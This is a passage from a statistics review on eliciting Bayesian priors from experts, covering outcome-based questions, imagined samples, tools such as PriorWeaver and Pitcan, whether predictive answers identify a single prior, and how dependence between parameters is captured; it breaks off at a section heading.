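A prior this flexible needs more information from the expert. In their tests, Bockting and colleagues tried to rely on outcomes but twice had to add other information. For the models with normally distributed outcomes, they added a question about R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains, because the program could not use outcomes alone to separate uncertainty about parameters from ordinary variation in the data. They also supplied the correlations between parameters, which they concede few experts could reasonably provide. They agree with earlier authors that whether experts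 should assess only observable quantities depends on the problem and the expert.

### Tests with simulated experts

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulation. The researchers choose a "true" prior, compute the answers that someone with exactly that belief would give, feed those answers to the program and check whether it recovers the original prior.

A prior's hyperparameters can usually be recovered from answers about outcomes. Bockting and colleagues (2023) tested four kinds of model. The first describes a psychology experiment on whether people judge statements to be true, and the program closely recovered its prior's 13 hyperparameters. Hartmann and colleagues simulated answers with random errors. For a prior made of two overlapping normal curves, about ten regions were enough to recover the hyperparameters. For models of a yes-or-no outcome with up to six coefficients,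 which have up to 27 hyperparameters, the estimates became accurate once the simulated expert had answered for about 15 sets of predictor values.

The tests of the normalizing flow had more mixed results. Bockting and colleagues ran each of four studies 30 times from different starting points. The program matched the expert's answers closely throughout, and it recovered a skewed prior without being set up to look for one. It also reproduced correlations between parameters, but this is less impressive because it had been given the exact values. In one study the 30 runs produced almost identical priors, but in the other three the priors differed noticeably for at least one parameter.

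Such tests are a sensible first step, because a method that failed them would be useless. They show that the search works when the answers are good, but not whether people can give such answers. In the psychology example, the simulated expert supplied nine quantiles for each of eight quantities, 72 numbers in all, plus a complete histogram for R². Bockting and colleagues deliberately chose such a large set so that any failure would be due to the algorithm, and they left tests with real experts for later.

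### A test with five people

Hartmann and colleagues tested their method in a small study with five doctoral students of computer science who had a reasonable knowledge of statistics. The task was to elicit priors for a model of how boys grow. The students gave six probabilities for the height of males at each of four ages, from birth to 17½ years. For comparison, they also answered direct questions about the model's parameters. Some parameters, like adult height, are easy to understand, but others control the shape of the growth curve in ways that are hard to picture.

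The paper sets one student's priors beside estimates from real growth data:

| Parameter | Estimate from data | Prior mean, outcome questions | Prior mean, parameter questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult height (cm) | 174.6 | 174.5 | 176.2 |
| Height around the growth spurt (cm) | 162.9 | 162.8 | 129.1 |
| Age at that height (years) | 14.6 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| First growth-rate constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
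| Second growth-rate constant | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

Outcome questions came closer on four of the five. The student's direct answer for height around the growth spurt was especially poor, at more than 30 cm too low. The direct answers also put the standard deviation for adult height at about 10 cm. That is a lot of uncertainty about an average, and the student may have been thinking of how much individual men differ.

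The outcome-based prior is much too narrow in places. Its standard deviation for the age parameter is only about 0.1 years, so it practically rules out the 14.6 years estimated from data. The direct answer was further off but left more room for error. The estimated precision was also low, at 6.9 for the outcome questions and 1.2 for the parameter questions. For a region with a probability of one sixth, a precision of 6.9 means that the stated figure typically differs from the fitted one by 13 percentage points. And agreement with growth data shows how much the student knew about boys' heights, not how well the prior captured the student's beliefs.

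On that second point, the only evidence is what the students themselves reported. In interviews, all five said they were more comfortable giving probabilities for heights than for parameters, and more confident that the resulting prior matched their beliefs. This is some evidence for asking about outcomes, since the students had statistical training and might have coped with parameters. But everyone has seen children grow, and few experts will be as familiar with the outcomes of their own models.

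## The case for asking for concrete cases and imagined samples

The doctor must still state probabilities when she is asked about outcomes. To say there is a 35% chance that four to six of 20 patients will respond, she must turn her memories of patients into a kind of number she rarely uses. Some methods instead ask her for cases, or counts of cases, and the facilitator converts her answers into probabilities.

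Xiao and colleagues cite experiments in which people reasoned better with frequencies ("7 out of 20") than with probabilities. They add that analysts setting priors often already have a dataset or particular examples in mind. One participant in their study, asked to predict the weights of gym members, pictured people he regularly saw at the gym. Pitcan points out that summaries become harder to communicate as the number of variables grows, whereas an example stays easy to give.

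*Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments* (Ouyang, Eng and colleagues, 2024) argues that people are comfortable giving best guesses but not saying how sure they are. Someone may readily put the chance of rain tomorrow at 20%, yet hesitate to say they are 90% certain that the chance lies between 10% and 30%. Similarly, the doctor can easily give her guess of 0.35 but will find it harder to give the width of her prior. Methods based on cases differ mainly in how they obtain that width.

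### Counting the patients behind a belief

In 1967 the statistician Robert Winkler compared several ways of eliciting a beta prior, two of which use samples (see "Which ways of asking people handle best" for how people coped with them). In the first, the equivalent prior sample, the facilitator asks the doctor what sample of patients would tell a newcomer as much about θ as she knows now. If she says 20 patients, of whom 7 responded, her prior is Beta(7, 13), without any fitting.

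The difficulty is in choosing the number 20. Suppose she has actually treated 200 similar patients and 70 responded. Taken literally, those counts give Beta(70, 130), which puts 95% of its probability between about 0.29 and 0.42, although she has said that 0.2 or 0.5 wouldn't surprise her much. Her wider range may be justified, because her patients may have been younger than those in the trial, or she may remember the recoveries best. Each of her patients should then count for less than one trial patient, but the question doesn't help her decide how much less.

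The number of patients a prior is worth is not fixed either. In *Being an informed Bayesian*, Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014) measure it by how many extra observations someone with a baseline prior would need to reach the same uncertainty after seeing the data. The number falls when the prior and data conflict, and it can be negative. Suppose a trial has 20 patients, the baseline prior is flat, and uncertainty is measured by the average squared distance from the true rate. If the true rate is 0.35, a Beta(7, 13) prior is worth about 31 extra patients. If the true rate is 0.6, using that prior is equivalent to losing about four patients. So when the doctor says "20 patients", she is also assuming that her patients resemble those in the trial.

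### Asking how new results would change her mind

In Winkler's second technique, the hypothetical future sample, the expert gives only best guesses. The doctor currently expects 35% of patients to respond, and she is asked what percentage she would expect after seeing 8 of the next 10 respond.

If her prior carries the weight of n patients, Bayes' rule makes her new estimate (0.35n + 8)/(n + 10). The facilitator sets this equal to her answer and solves for n:

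n = 10 × (0.8 − new estimate) / (new estimate − 0.35)

| Estimate after 8 of 10 respond | Implied earlier patients | Prior | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 12.5 | Beta(4.4, 8.1) | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 20 | Beta(7, 13) | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 35 | Beta(12.3, 22.8) | 0.08 |
| 0.40 | 80 | Beta(28, 52) | 0.05 |

The imagined result should be some way from her current guess. If 5 of 10 patients respond, an answer of 0.40 again implies 20 earlier patients, but 0.39 implies 27.5 and 0.41 implies 15. If 8 of 10 respond, answers one percentage point too low or too high imply about 22 and 18. This is much steadier than Chaloner and Duncan's questions about neighbouring counts. *A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution*, whose own method used imaginary results, credits the idea to the statistician I. J. Good.

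Under Beta(7, 13), though, the probability of eight or more responders among ten patients is only 1.7%. A doctor who saw such a surprising result might reasonably wonder whether these were the same kind of patients, but the formula doesn't allow for that possibility.

The technique also assumes that she revises her estimates as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose her belief is Beta(7, 13), but she raises her estimate from 0.35 to only 0.40, a third of the correct change. The facilitator will infer that her prior is equivalent to data from 80 patients instead of 20. A person who updates too little therefore appears too certain, and the analysis of the real data then gives her prior too much weight. If 5 of 10 trial patients respond, her true prior leads to an estimate of 0.40, but Beta(28, 52) leads to 0.37.

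A single answer can't show whether an expert is stubborn or knowledgeable, but several answers may. If the same doctor is asked about 80 responders among 100 patients and again moves a third of the way, she says 0.475, which implies 260 earlier patients. Someone whose knowledge was equivalent to 80 earlier patients would say 0.60. *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (2023) lists among its principles that experts should give assessments both with and without hypothetical data, which gives another chance to compare answers.

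### Sixteen imagined trials

Ouyang and colleagues turned this idea into a full procedure and tried it on ten clinicians, two physicians and eight physical therapists. The trial, Walk 'n Watch, tested an exercise programme for people recovering from a stroke. Twelve hospitals started with usual care and switched to the programme in groups, so a general change in care over time could be mistaken for an effect of the programme. The prior was for that change, measured as the difference in metres between patients' average improvement in a six-minute walking test under usual care in 2021 and in 2022.

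The clinicians first answered without any data. They then answered for 15 imagined results, which combined three sample sizes (10, 30 or 100 patients from each year) with five observed changes (none, 10 metres up or down, 30 metres up or down). Each answer was a single number of metres, so nobody had to state a probability.

With a normal prior, the estimate after seeing data is a weighted average:

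(n₀ × prior mean + n × observed change) / (n₀ + n)

Here n is the number of patients from each year and n₀ is the prior's weight on the same scale. Suppose a clinician expects no change, but would estimate an improvement of 5 metres if data from 10 patients a year showed an improvement of 10 metres. Her estimate is halfway between her prior expectation and the data, so n₀ is 10. To be consistent, she should say 7.5 metres if the same change came from 30 patients a year, and 9.1 if it came from 100. The program chooses the prior mean and weight that bring the formula closest to all 16 answers. The root mean square of the remaining gaps measures how incoherent the answers are.

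At first the gaps ranged from 1.2 to 21.7 metres, and only three clinicians had gaps below 3 metres. Ouyang and colleagues sent each clinician a table comparing her answers with the best-fitting values and explained where they clashed. They also gave the general rule that an answer should lie between the initial guess and the data, and closer to the data for larger samples. Seven clinicians then revised their answers, this time seeing all 16 at once. Five of the seven had started with gaps of 6 metres or more, and four of those five ended with gaps below 4 metres.

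The improvement is large, but the clinicians had just read instructions for achieving it, and some reported feeling pressured to revise. The priors also changed more than the paper implies. It describes most of the changes as modest, yet one clinician's standard deviation fell from 15.2 to 7.4 metres, which quadruples the weight of that prior.

Ouyang and colleagues treat coherence as the real test of an elicited prior. If an expert sees the trial's data and rejects the posterior, and had no reason to change her mind in the meantime, then the prior never expressed her belief. The most coherent clinician shows the limits of this test. Her first prior had a mean of −0.3 metres and a standard deviation of 0.2. After revision, the mean, the standard deviation and the remaining gap were all zero to one decimal place. In effect, she answered "no change" whatever the data, even with 100 patients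 a year and a difference of 30 metres. Ouyang and colleagues doubt that such certainty could be justified. This is the extreme case of updating too little, and asking about more scenarios doesn't reveal it, because ignoring all data is coherent.

The questionnaire may also have led clinicians to give answers that a normal prior can't match. Its instructions allowed them to give little weight to a result that seemed implausibly large, but in the formula, the weight on the data depends on the number of patients, not on the size of the result. A clinician who accepts half of a 10-metre change but dismisses a 30-metre change as a fluke therefore counts as incoherent, although her prior may just not be normal.

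### Choosing among simulated charts

An expert can also recognise plausible samples instead of imagining them. *Graphical prior elicitation in univariate models* (Casement and Kahle, 2018) proposes a method in which the doctor would see, say, five bar charts of responders and non-responders. A program simulates each chart at a different response rate. She picks the most realistic one, and the program draws five more from a narrower range of rates around her choice. After several rounds it settles on one rate, perhaps 0.33, and uses it as the mode of her prior.

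Her choices show only the centre of her prior. To set its width, she tells the program roughly how many observations her experience is based on, which is again the equivalent prior sample. If she says 20, the prior is Beta(7, 13). If she counts all 200 of her patients, the prior has ten times as much weight.

*The phoropter method* (Casement and Kahle, 2022) omits that question. The method is named after the device opticians use when they ask whether lens one or lens two is clearer. The expert first looks at several charts simulated at a single rate, to learn how much samples vary by chance. She then compares two charts at a time, one simulated at the program's current rate and one at a newly proposed rate, and says which sample she is more likely to see.

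If she finds the new chart at least as likely, the program moves to the new rate. If she prefers the current chart, she chooses one of three strengths of preference, and the program moves with a probability of about a third, about 4%, or practically zero. This imitates the Metropolis algorithm, a standard way of drawing samples from a distribution. In the long run, the program spends the most time at the rates she finds most plausible, so the visited rates show the centre and width of her belief. The program then fits a beta distribution to these rates.

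Limiting the expert to a few degrees of preference adds little error in simulations. With four possible probabilities of moving, the program gave any event a probability within about 2 to 3 percentage points of the correct one, on average. But those simulations ran for 5,000 steps, and the demonstration with an expert used 100 choices. Each rate is also close to the one before it, so 100 choices provide far fewer than 100 independent draws.

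Casement and Kahle also assume that it makes no material difference whether the expert compares samples or response rates. The algorithm requires the relative plausibility of two response rates, but the expert compares two samples. For a doctor whose belief is Beta(7, 13), a rate of 0.6 is 0.07 times as plausible as 0.35. Yet 12 responders among 20 patients are 0.26 times as likely as seven, because chance can produce 12 even when the true rate is lower. If she answers the question as asked, the prior will be too wide. Larger samples reduce the problem. With 100 patients, 60 responders are 0.11 times as likely as 35.

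### Building a whole dataset

PriorWeaver, the tool that Xiao and colleagues built, asks the expert to invent a dataset. One of their test tasks was to predict exam scores from study hours and attendance, which is example B with a second predictor. A teacher would use it like this:

1. Single variables. In a histogram for each variable, she clicks on cells to add data points. Each click adds one value, which the program places at random within the chosen bin.
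2. Combinations. In a scatterplot of two variables, or in a plot with a parallel axis for every variable, she marks out ranges and has the program generate students within them. In the second plot, each student is a line that crosses all the axes. She can also connect loose values from the histograms into complete students.
3. Resampling. The program discards incomplete students. From the rest it draws 50 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and repeats this until it has 100 resamples of 50 students.
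4. Fitting. It fits the regression to each resample, which gives 100 estimates of every parameter. To each set of estimates it fits nine families of distribution, such as the normal and the gamma, and keeps the best as the prior.

The teacher then sees the scores that these priors predict and can add or remove students. She never has to think about a slope. In a comparison with a roulette tool for parameters, people new to Bayesian analysis found it easier to express what they knew with PriorWeaver. (How much of the relationships between variables survives in the priors is the subject of a later section.)

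The width of the priors depends partly on the resample size of 50, which the teacher never chose. If the scores she enters scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 12 points, and study hours have a standard deviation of 4, the slope estimates from resamples of 50 students will have a standard deviation of about 12/(4 × √50), or 0.42. With 200 students per resample, it would be 0.21. The resamples would need only about nine students each to produce the standard deviation of 1 that the teacher had in section 1.

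Entering every student ten times over would not change the prior, because the proportions would stay the same. One participant in the study said that the number of points could represent the weight of a relationship, but this is true only of the number in one group relative to another. If the doctor in example A could use the same procedure (PriorWeaver handles only continuous variables), she would get a prior with the weight of about 49 patients whether she entered 7 responders and 13 non-responders or 70 and 130.

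A teacher may believe that scores lie within about 3 points of a straight line and still have little idea how steep the line is. PriorWeaver would give the slope a standard deviation of 0.11, as though she knew it almost exactly. She could widen the prior by scattering her cases more, but then she would also be claiming that students vary more. A single dataset shows only how students differ from one another, so she can't use it to express her uncertainty about which of several datasets is right.

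The tool's display of predicted scores is unlikely to alert her, because the predictions' spread depends little on the slope's. For a student who works 4 hours more than average, the predictions have a standard deviation of about 12.1 points if the slope's is 0.42, and 12.6 if it is 1. Xiao and colleagues say that other ways of deriving priors from the dataset deserve study, and suggest letting people attach confidence weights to parts of what they enter. Something like these weights seems necessary if the prior's width is to come from the expert.

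### Rating the examples

In Pitcan, the expert supplies example values and rates how plausible each one is. The doctor might offer response rates of 0.2, 0.33 and 0.5. If her belief is Beta(7, 13) and she gives 0.33 a rating of 1, she should give 0.2 a rating of about 0.42 and 0.5 a rating of about 0.36. A program then uses least squares to find the distribution whose curve best fits her ratings. The ratings need only be right relative to each other, because the program can also estimate their scale.

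Mikkola and colleagues think a full density is too much to ask of most experts. Pitcan accepts that people do this badly and calculates how inaccurate an expert's ratings of her examples can be before it is better to ignore them and fit the distribution to the examples alone, by maximum likelihood. The error of the maximum likelihood fit depends only on the examples. The error of the fit with ratings is zero if she rates perfectly and grows in proportion to her rating error, so beyond some threshold it is the larger of the two. For the centre of a normal distribution, ratings help as long as they are typically off by less than 64% of their true value. For one shape parameter of a beta distribution, the threshold is 66%. In simulations with 30 examples, the thresholds were a little lower, at 58% and 65%.

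These thresholds assume that the examples are random draws from the expert's belief. Pitcan doubts that people give examples like that, since someone who has just said 0.33 is unlikely to follow it with 0.34. The expert will spread her examples out, and a program that treats them as random draws will get her belief wrong. In that case the ratings are useful even if they are less accurate. Spreading the examples out also improves the fit when ratings are used, but only up to a point, because an expert can say little about how plausible a value is if she considers it impossible. The best pair of values for estimating the centre of a normal belief lies roughly 1.1 to 1.6 standard deviations on either side of it, which for the doctor means rates near 0.2 and 0.5.

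Nobody has measured how accurately experts rate their own examples, so Pitcan used a substitute: eleven datasets, from studies published between 1978 and 2020, in which people estimated annual deaths from various causes. In the median dataset, a cause that kills 100 times as many people as another received an estimate only about nine times as high. Even after a correction for this compression, the remaining error was between 79% and 197%, above the threshold in every dataset.

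That is discouraging, but recalling facts about up to 41 causes of death is a different task from comparing a few response rates, so Pitcan treats these figures as an upper limit on the error to expect in elicitation. That limit may be too low, because each dataset contains averages or medians over 39 to 85 people, and a single expert would be less accurate than the group.

Pitcan also simulated experts who compress and err as much as the people in these studies did. For a normal distribution, the estimated centre stayed almost unbiased, and with 80 examples it was close to the truth in 72 to 81% of runs. The shape parameter of the beta distribution was biased, and the success rate levelled off at about a third even with more examples. An expert this unreliable could still convey where her belief is centred, but a facilitator would need another way to find out how sure she is.

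## Whether answers about outcomes determine a single prior

The main theoretical objection to asking about outcomes is that any prediction, such as a doctor's about the next ten patients, mixes uncertainty about a parameter with chance variation between individuals. A prior should contain only the uncertainty about the parameter. If the facilitator can't separate that from the chance variation, several priors may fit the expert's answers equally well.

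### Different priors with the same predictions

Suppose the teacher predicts one student's score on a new test with a maximum of 50 points. Her prior on the average score of all such students is normal with standard deviation s, and individual scores vary normally around the average with standard deviation σ. Her prediction for a single student then has variance

s² + σ²

The standard deviation of her prediction is 5 whether s is 3 and σ is 4 or s is 4 and σ is 3. If the means are also the same, the two predictions are identical, so no question about a single student's score can show which pair describes her belief, and both pairs would pass a predictive check on single scores.

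The difference matters once data arrive. If the first student scores 10 points more than the teacher expected, Bayes' rule raises her estimate of the average by 3.6 points when s is 3, but by 6.4 when s is 4.

The facilitator can separate the two cases by asking about the average score of several students. For n students, the variance of her prediction is s² + σ²/n, because averaging reduces the effect of differences between students but not her uncertainty about the overall average. With 16 students, the standard deviation is about 3.2 if s is 3, and about 4.1 if s is 4. If the facilitator already knows σ, perhaps from records of similar tests, he can instead subtract σ² from the variance of her prediction for a single student to get s².

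Response rates have no separate σ, because θ itself determines how much patients vary by chance. Yet a prediction for one patient reveals only the mean of the prior. The doctor gives the next patient a 35% chance of responding whether her prior is Beta(7, 13) or Beta(70, 130). If μ is the mean of the prior, the number of responders among n patients has variance

nμ(1 − μ)(a + b + n)/(a + b + 1)

For a single patient, the terms containing a + b cancel. For larger groups they don't, and the spread of the count reveals the spread of the prior. The table gives the standard deviation of the number of responders:

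| Belief about θ | 1 patient | 20 patients | 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1.75, 3.25) | 0.48 | 4.4 | 20.0 |
| Beta(7, 13) | 0.48 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Beta(70, 130) | 0.48 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Exactly 0.35 | 0.48 | 2.1 | 4.8 |

Answers about outcomes in groups of 20 can be used to distinguish a vague prior from a moderately informative one, but they barely help to distinguish a prior as informative as data from 200 patients from complete certainty.

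The table also relies on the assumption that the prior is a beta distribution. Without that assumption, many priors are consistent with even a complete set of answers. Predictions for n patients depend on the prior only through the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ, so predictions for two patients depend only on its mean and variance. A prior that puts half its probability on a rate of 0.246 and half on 0.454 has the same mean and variance as Beta(7, 13). Both priors therefore give a 13.3% chance that two patients both respond and a 43.3% chance that neither does.

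Answers about larger groups don't determine a single prior either. For example, one prior allows only eleven response rates, yet it agrees exactly with Beta(7, 13) on the probability of every count from 0 to 20. De Finetti's theorem gives a single prior only because it assumes beliefs about series of every length.

### Why working backwards magnifies errors

In general, the facilitator has to solve the equation for the prior predictive distribution in reverse:

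p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

The analyst has p(y) from the expert's answers and p(y | θ) from the data model, and the unknown p(θ) is inside the integral. Mikkola and colleagues call this a Fredholm integral equation of the first kind, a standard example of an ill-posed problem. *A general approach to posterior contraction in nonparametric inverse problems* (2014) explains that the inverse is not continuous in many such problems. An arbitrarily small change in the input can then produce a large change in the result, so simply reversing the calculation doesn't work.

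This is because the integral takes averages, which smooths out detail. Suppose σ is known to be 4 in the test example, and the prior on the average is broad but has a ripple that rises and falls by 50% every 8 points. Individual variation smooths the ripple so much that the distribution of predicted scores rises and falls by less than 0.4%. The expert's answers would be practically the same with or without the ripple.

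To work back from the answers to the prior, the facilitator has to magnify any ripple in the answers. A ripple that repeats every 8 points grows by a factor of about 140. If the teacher's probabilities are off by 1% in such a pattern, the prior that reproduces them exactly has to swing by about 140%, which would require negative probabilities. For a ripple that repeats every 4 points, the factor is about 370 million. So although perfect answers would determine a single prior here, since σ is known, real answers are far too imprecise to do so.

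Questions about parameters don't guarantee a unique prior either, as Stefan and colleagues showed for quartiles. But each further quantile fixes the prior's cumulative distribution at another point, and an error of one percentage point in an answer remains the same size in the prior. Answers to further questions about outcomes may only repeat what the facilitator already knows, or add detail that is too inaccurate to use.

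### Remedies that add assumptions

The usual remedy is to choose a family of priors in advance. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) notes that this leaves only the hyperparameters to find. It rules out rippled priors and the prior with eleven response rates. Within the beta family, the doctor's mean and standard deviation for the count among 20 patients determine a and b.

The result can still be imprecise, because a small change in the standard deviation can greatly change the weight of the prior. With an expected count of seven, a standard deviation of 2.7 implies a prior with the weight of about 31 patients, while 3.2 implies only about 14. As with the fits to quartiles, the facilitator, not the doctor, chooses the shape of the prior.

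Choosing a family of priors doesn't always determine a single prior, either. In the test example, both candidate priors are normal. Hartmann and colleagues prove that as the regions of outcomes become finer, their estimates approach the expert's true hyperparameters, but only if different hyperparameters always imply different predictions. Their own example of a prior made of two normal curves, with variances σ₁² and σ₂², can violate this condition, though they suggest in a footnote that the condition may cause no trouble in practice. The predictions depend on σ², σ₁² and σ₂² only through the sums σ² + σ₁² and σ² + σ₂². The expert's answers therefore can't determine all three variances, however many regions she assesses, and at least one must come from another source.

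The difficulty grows with the complexity of the model. Mikkola and colleagues report a warning from Stefan and colleagues that when a model's parameters are highly correlated, different combinations of priors can lead to similar predictions. In Example B, for instance, a student who studies five hours a week has an expected score of 50 if the intercept is 40 and the slope is 2, but also if the intercept is 30 and the slope is 4. A question about students who study ten hours would distinguish the two, but in other models the facilitator may not find a question that does so.

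Manderson and Goudie (2023), in *Translating predictive distributions into informative priors*, show with a model of survival times that even a complete distribution of outcomes may not determine a single prior. In their target distribution, 5% of patients are cured and never experience the event. The model's parameters included a shape γ, an intercept β₀ and the effects of four patient characteristics. Their program matched the target closely in every run, but the priors for γ and β₀ varied between runs. The target determined only the product of γ and the exponential of β₀.

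When the program selected priors only by how well they matched the target, it also consistently put the effects of the characteristics close to zero. An analyst who used such a prior would be claiming that these characteristics hardly matter, even though wider priors on the effects matched the target about as well.

Among equally good fits, Manderson and Goudie prefer the prior with the larger standard deviations. This cautious rule avoids claiming knowledge that the expert never expressed. In the survival model, it made the priors for γ and β₀ more similar across runs, but the priors for the patient characteristics could still be skewed in either direction.

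The rule can't separate s from σ in the test example, though. If the facilitator had to choose both and took the largest possible s, he would get s = 5 and σ = 0, meaning that every student gets the same score. Manderson and Goudie therefore say that in models with added noise, one will generally need to set the prior for the noise variance from knowledge of how the measurements were made.

Another option is to require the prior to be smooth. This is a form of regularization, which CUQI-DTU's online guide *Prior information and Bayesian inverse problems* describes as minimizing the mismatch with the data plus a penalty for solutions that lack some desired property. Mikkola and colleagues describe the use of Tikhonov regularization for priors, where the desired property is smoothness. They consider this natural because probability densities are usually smooth.

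The smoothness penalty removes ripples, but it can't show whether the teacher's normal prior has a standard deviation of 3 or 4, because both priors are smooth. A strong penalty can also remove features that reflect real beliefs. For example, a doctor might believe that a drug either works well or hardly works at all. Her prior should then have two peaks, which a strong penalty could merge into one.

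Bockting and colleagues use normalizing flows, which leave the shape of the prior almost entirely open. They suggest repeating the fit from different starting points, asking the expert to reject any priors she finds unreasonable, and averaging the rest. The average keeps some of the disagreement between runs. But it weights each run by how well it matches the answers, and how often a particular prior turns up depends on the search algorithm. If ten runs end near one prior and twenty near another, that doesn't mean the expert finds the second twice as plausible.

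### Remedies that add information

A facilitator can also ask the expert for something that her earlier answers didn't contain. Mikkola and colleagues cite a 1988 proposal by Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler to have the expert consider only the mean of the outcomes, and to use other questions to find out how much individual outcomes vary. In the test example, the facilitator could ask for the average of 16 students as well as the score of one. If her standard deviations are 3.16 and 5, then

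s² = (16 × 3.16² − 5²)/15

which gives an s of 3. He could also ask how far apart two students' scores are likely to be. Uncertainty about the overall average has no effect on that difference, whose standard deviation is 5.7 if σ is 4 and 4.2 if σ is 3.

These questions work only if the expert understands how averages behave. If the teacher doesn't realise that an average varies less than a single score and answers 5 both times, the calculation gives s = 5 and σ = 0, the same absurd result as before. A larger group reduces the effect of chance, but the average of a very large group is practically the parameter itself. Asking about averages therefore loses some of the advantage of asking about familiar, individual outcomes.

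Bockting and colleagues used R² for the same purpose. If the teacher's answers establish how far apart the averages of three groups of students are, a value for R² shows how large σ is compared with those differences. Any spread in her predictions that σ doesn't explain must come from uncertainty about the parameters. R² alone can't determine σ, because it is a ratio and stays the same if σ and all the differences double. In another of Manderson and Goudie's examples, which used only a target for R², the prior for the noise variance changed from run to run even when the match to the target was excellent.

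Even with R², the repeated runs by Bockting and colleagues didn't always produce the same prior. In the test with normal priors, the priors for two differences between groups varied from run to run, probably because the intercept affected the answers about all three groups, while each difference affected the answers about only one. Bockting and colleagues attribute the variation to the limited information in the answers, not to a failure of the method.

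Bockting and Bürkner encountered the same limit in an example for their software, where a fixed set of answers did not determine the width of a flexible joint prior. In *Simulation-based expert prior elicitation*, Bockting (2026) treats this as a key challenge for the field, because the expert may not be able to give the information needed to identify a prior.

The most direct solution is to add a question about a parameter, such as how precisely the teacher knows the average of all students. If s is 3, she should think her best guess is as likely to be within 2.0 points of that average as further away. If s is 4, the distance is 2.7 points. One such answer provides the information missing from her predictions for single students. But this helps only with parameters that she can interpret, and the facilitator may have asked about outcomes because the teacher couldn't interpret the parameters.

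Mikkola and colleagues propose a formula for combining the two kinds of answer:

p(θ | all answers) ∝ p(answers about outcomes | θ) × p(answers about parameters | θ) × p(θ)

Here the facilitator treats the expert's answers as data. The last factor is his own starting distribution for what she believes, which can be vague. The other two describe how she would answer if she thought a particular value of θ was true. Multiplying them assumes that, for a given θ, her answers to the two kinds of question are independent. That is doubtful if the doctor first says 0.35 and then converts that to seven patients in 20. The formula would then count the same judgement twice and make the prior too narrow.

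Assuming that the doctor has one true value of θ in mind is also a problem, because if she is unsure about θ, she has no such value. Under that assumption, each additional answer tends to narrow the result, so its width may depend more on how many questions she answered than on how much she knows. Fitting one prior to both sets of answers, as Bockting and Bürkner's software can do, avoids this because the prior must also match her stated uncertainty.

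Some of the missing information may not have to come from the expert. Manderson and Goudie returned to the growth model that Hartmann and colleagues had tested on five students, and fixed the prior for the measurement error in advance, with a median of 1 cm. Their runs still produced two distinct priors for height around the growth spurt, and the two fitted about equally well. For a child whose measurements contained little information, the posterior depended strongly on which prior they used.

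A facilitator can look for such problems before questioning the expert. Bockting and colleagues recommend changing one aspect of the prior at a time and checking whether the simulated answers change. If they don't, the planned questions can't determine that aspect. This check can miss a trade-off, though. In the test example, changing either s or σ alone alters the predictions, so both would appear well determined. It is safer to also simulate an expert's answers and fit the prior to them repeatedly from different starting points. If some runs end with s near 3 and others with s near 4, the facilitator needs another question.

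## How relationships between variables are captured

The teacher in example B believes that students who study more score higher. The model expresses this relationship between two observed variables through the slope β. Her beliefs about the parameters may also be linked, so that learning one parameter would change what she believes about the other. Suppose she is fairly sure that students who study five hours a week average 65 points, but unsure how much study helps. If β is 4, the intercept α must then be about 45, and if β is 2, α must be about 55.

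*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) defines dependence in terms of a person's beliefs. Two quantities are independent for her if information about one would not change her beliefs about the other. Two teachers who agree about their students can therefore still disagree about whether two quantities are dependent.

Hours and scores can be related without any dependence between a teacher's beliefs about α and β, and the reverse is also possible. A teacher who is certain that the intercept α is 40 and the slope β is 2 sees a clear link between hours and scores, but she has no uncertainty about the parameters that could be dependent. Another teacher may suspect that studying makes no difference, so her prior on β is centred on zero. If she knows the average score at five hours, her beliefs about α and β are still strongly dependent.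 People use "correlation" for both relationships, which can lead to mistakes because the two can have opposite signs. If a teacher knows the average at five hours and expects scores to rise with study, the correlation between hours and scores is positive and the one between α and β is negative.

According to Mikkola and colleagues, some elicitation methods can handle only one parameter at a time. A facilitator who multiplies the resulting priors together assumes that the parameters are independent, which the expert may not believe.

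### Deriving the dependence from average scores

Suppose the facilitator asks about two average scores, one for all students who don't study and one for all students who study ten hours a week. The teacher says 50 for the first group and 80 for the second, each with a standard deviation of 5. She adds that learning one average would not change her view of the other.

The intercept α is the first average. The slope is the difference between the averages divided by ten, so its mean is 3 and its variance is

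(5² + 5²)/10² = 0.5

which gives a standard deviation of 0.71. The first average enters the slope with a minus sign, so a higher intercept means a flatter line. The covariance of α and β is −5²/10 = −2.5, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of −0.71. Nobody had to ask her for it.

If an analyst writes down the right prior for α and the right prior for β but leaves out the correlation, the uncertainty about the average scores changes:

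| Weekly hours | Expected average | Standard deviation with the correlation | Standard deviation without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 65 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 80 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

The prior without the correlation is inconsistent with the teacher's standard deviation of 5 for the average at ten hours. Under that prior, the chance that this average exceeds 90 is about 12%, but she would put it at 2%.

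Edward Bedrick, Ronald Christensen and Wesley Johnson proposed this kind of prior in 1996 and called it a conditional means prior, because the expert states beliefs about the mean outcome under given conditions. The number of conditions must equal the number of coefficients in the model. The questions are about averages, so the teacher has to ignore the variation between individual students, as in the previous section.

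The method also suits logistic regression, whose coefficients the doctor in example A couldn't convert into percentages. Suppose the response rate depends on age. She gives Beta(7, 13) for 40-year-olds and Beta(4, 16) for 70-year-olds, and judges the two rates independent. A program converts both rates to log odds and joins them with a straight line. The coefficient per ten years of age then has a mean of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and its correlation with the log odds at age 40 is −0.63.

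Low Choy, James and Mengersen (2009), in *Expert elicitation and its interface with technology*, describe Elicitator, a program that extends this approach. For each of a series of sites with known characteristics, an ecologist gives a best estimate and a range for the probability that a species is present. The program fits a beta distribution to each answer and then a regression to all of them. Because there can be more sites than coefficients, the regression can show that her answers don't follow any curve the model allows. But if the analyst takes the width of the prior from the standard errors of this regression, the prior will be roughly half as wide when the ecologist rates 40 similar sites instead of 10, even though she knows no more.

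### When the averages are not independent

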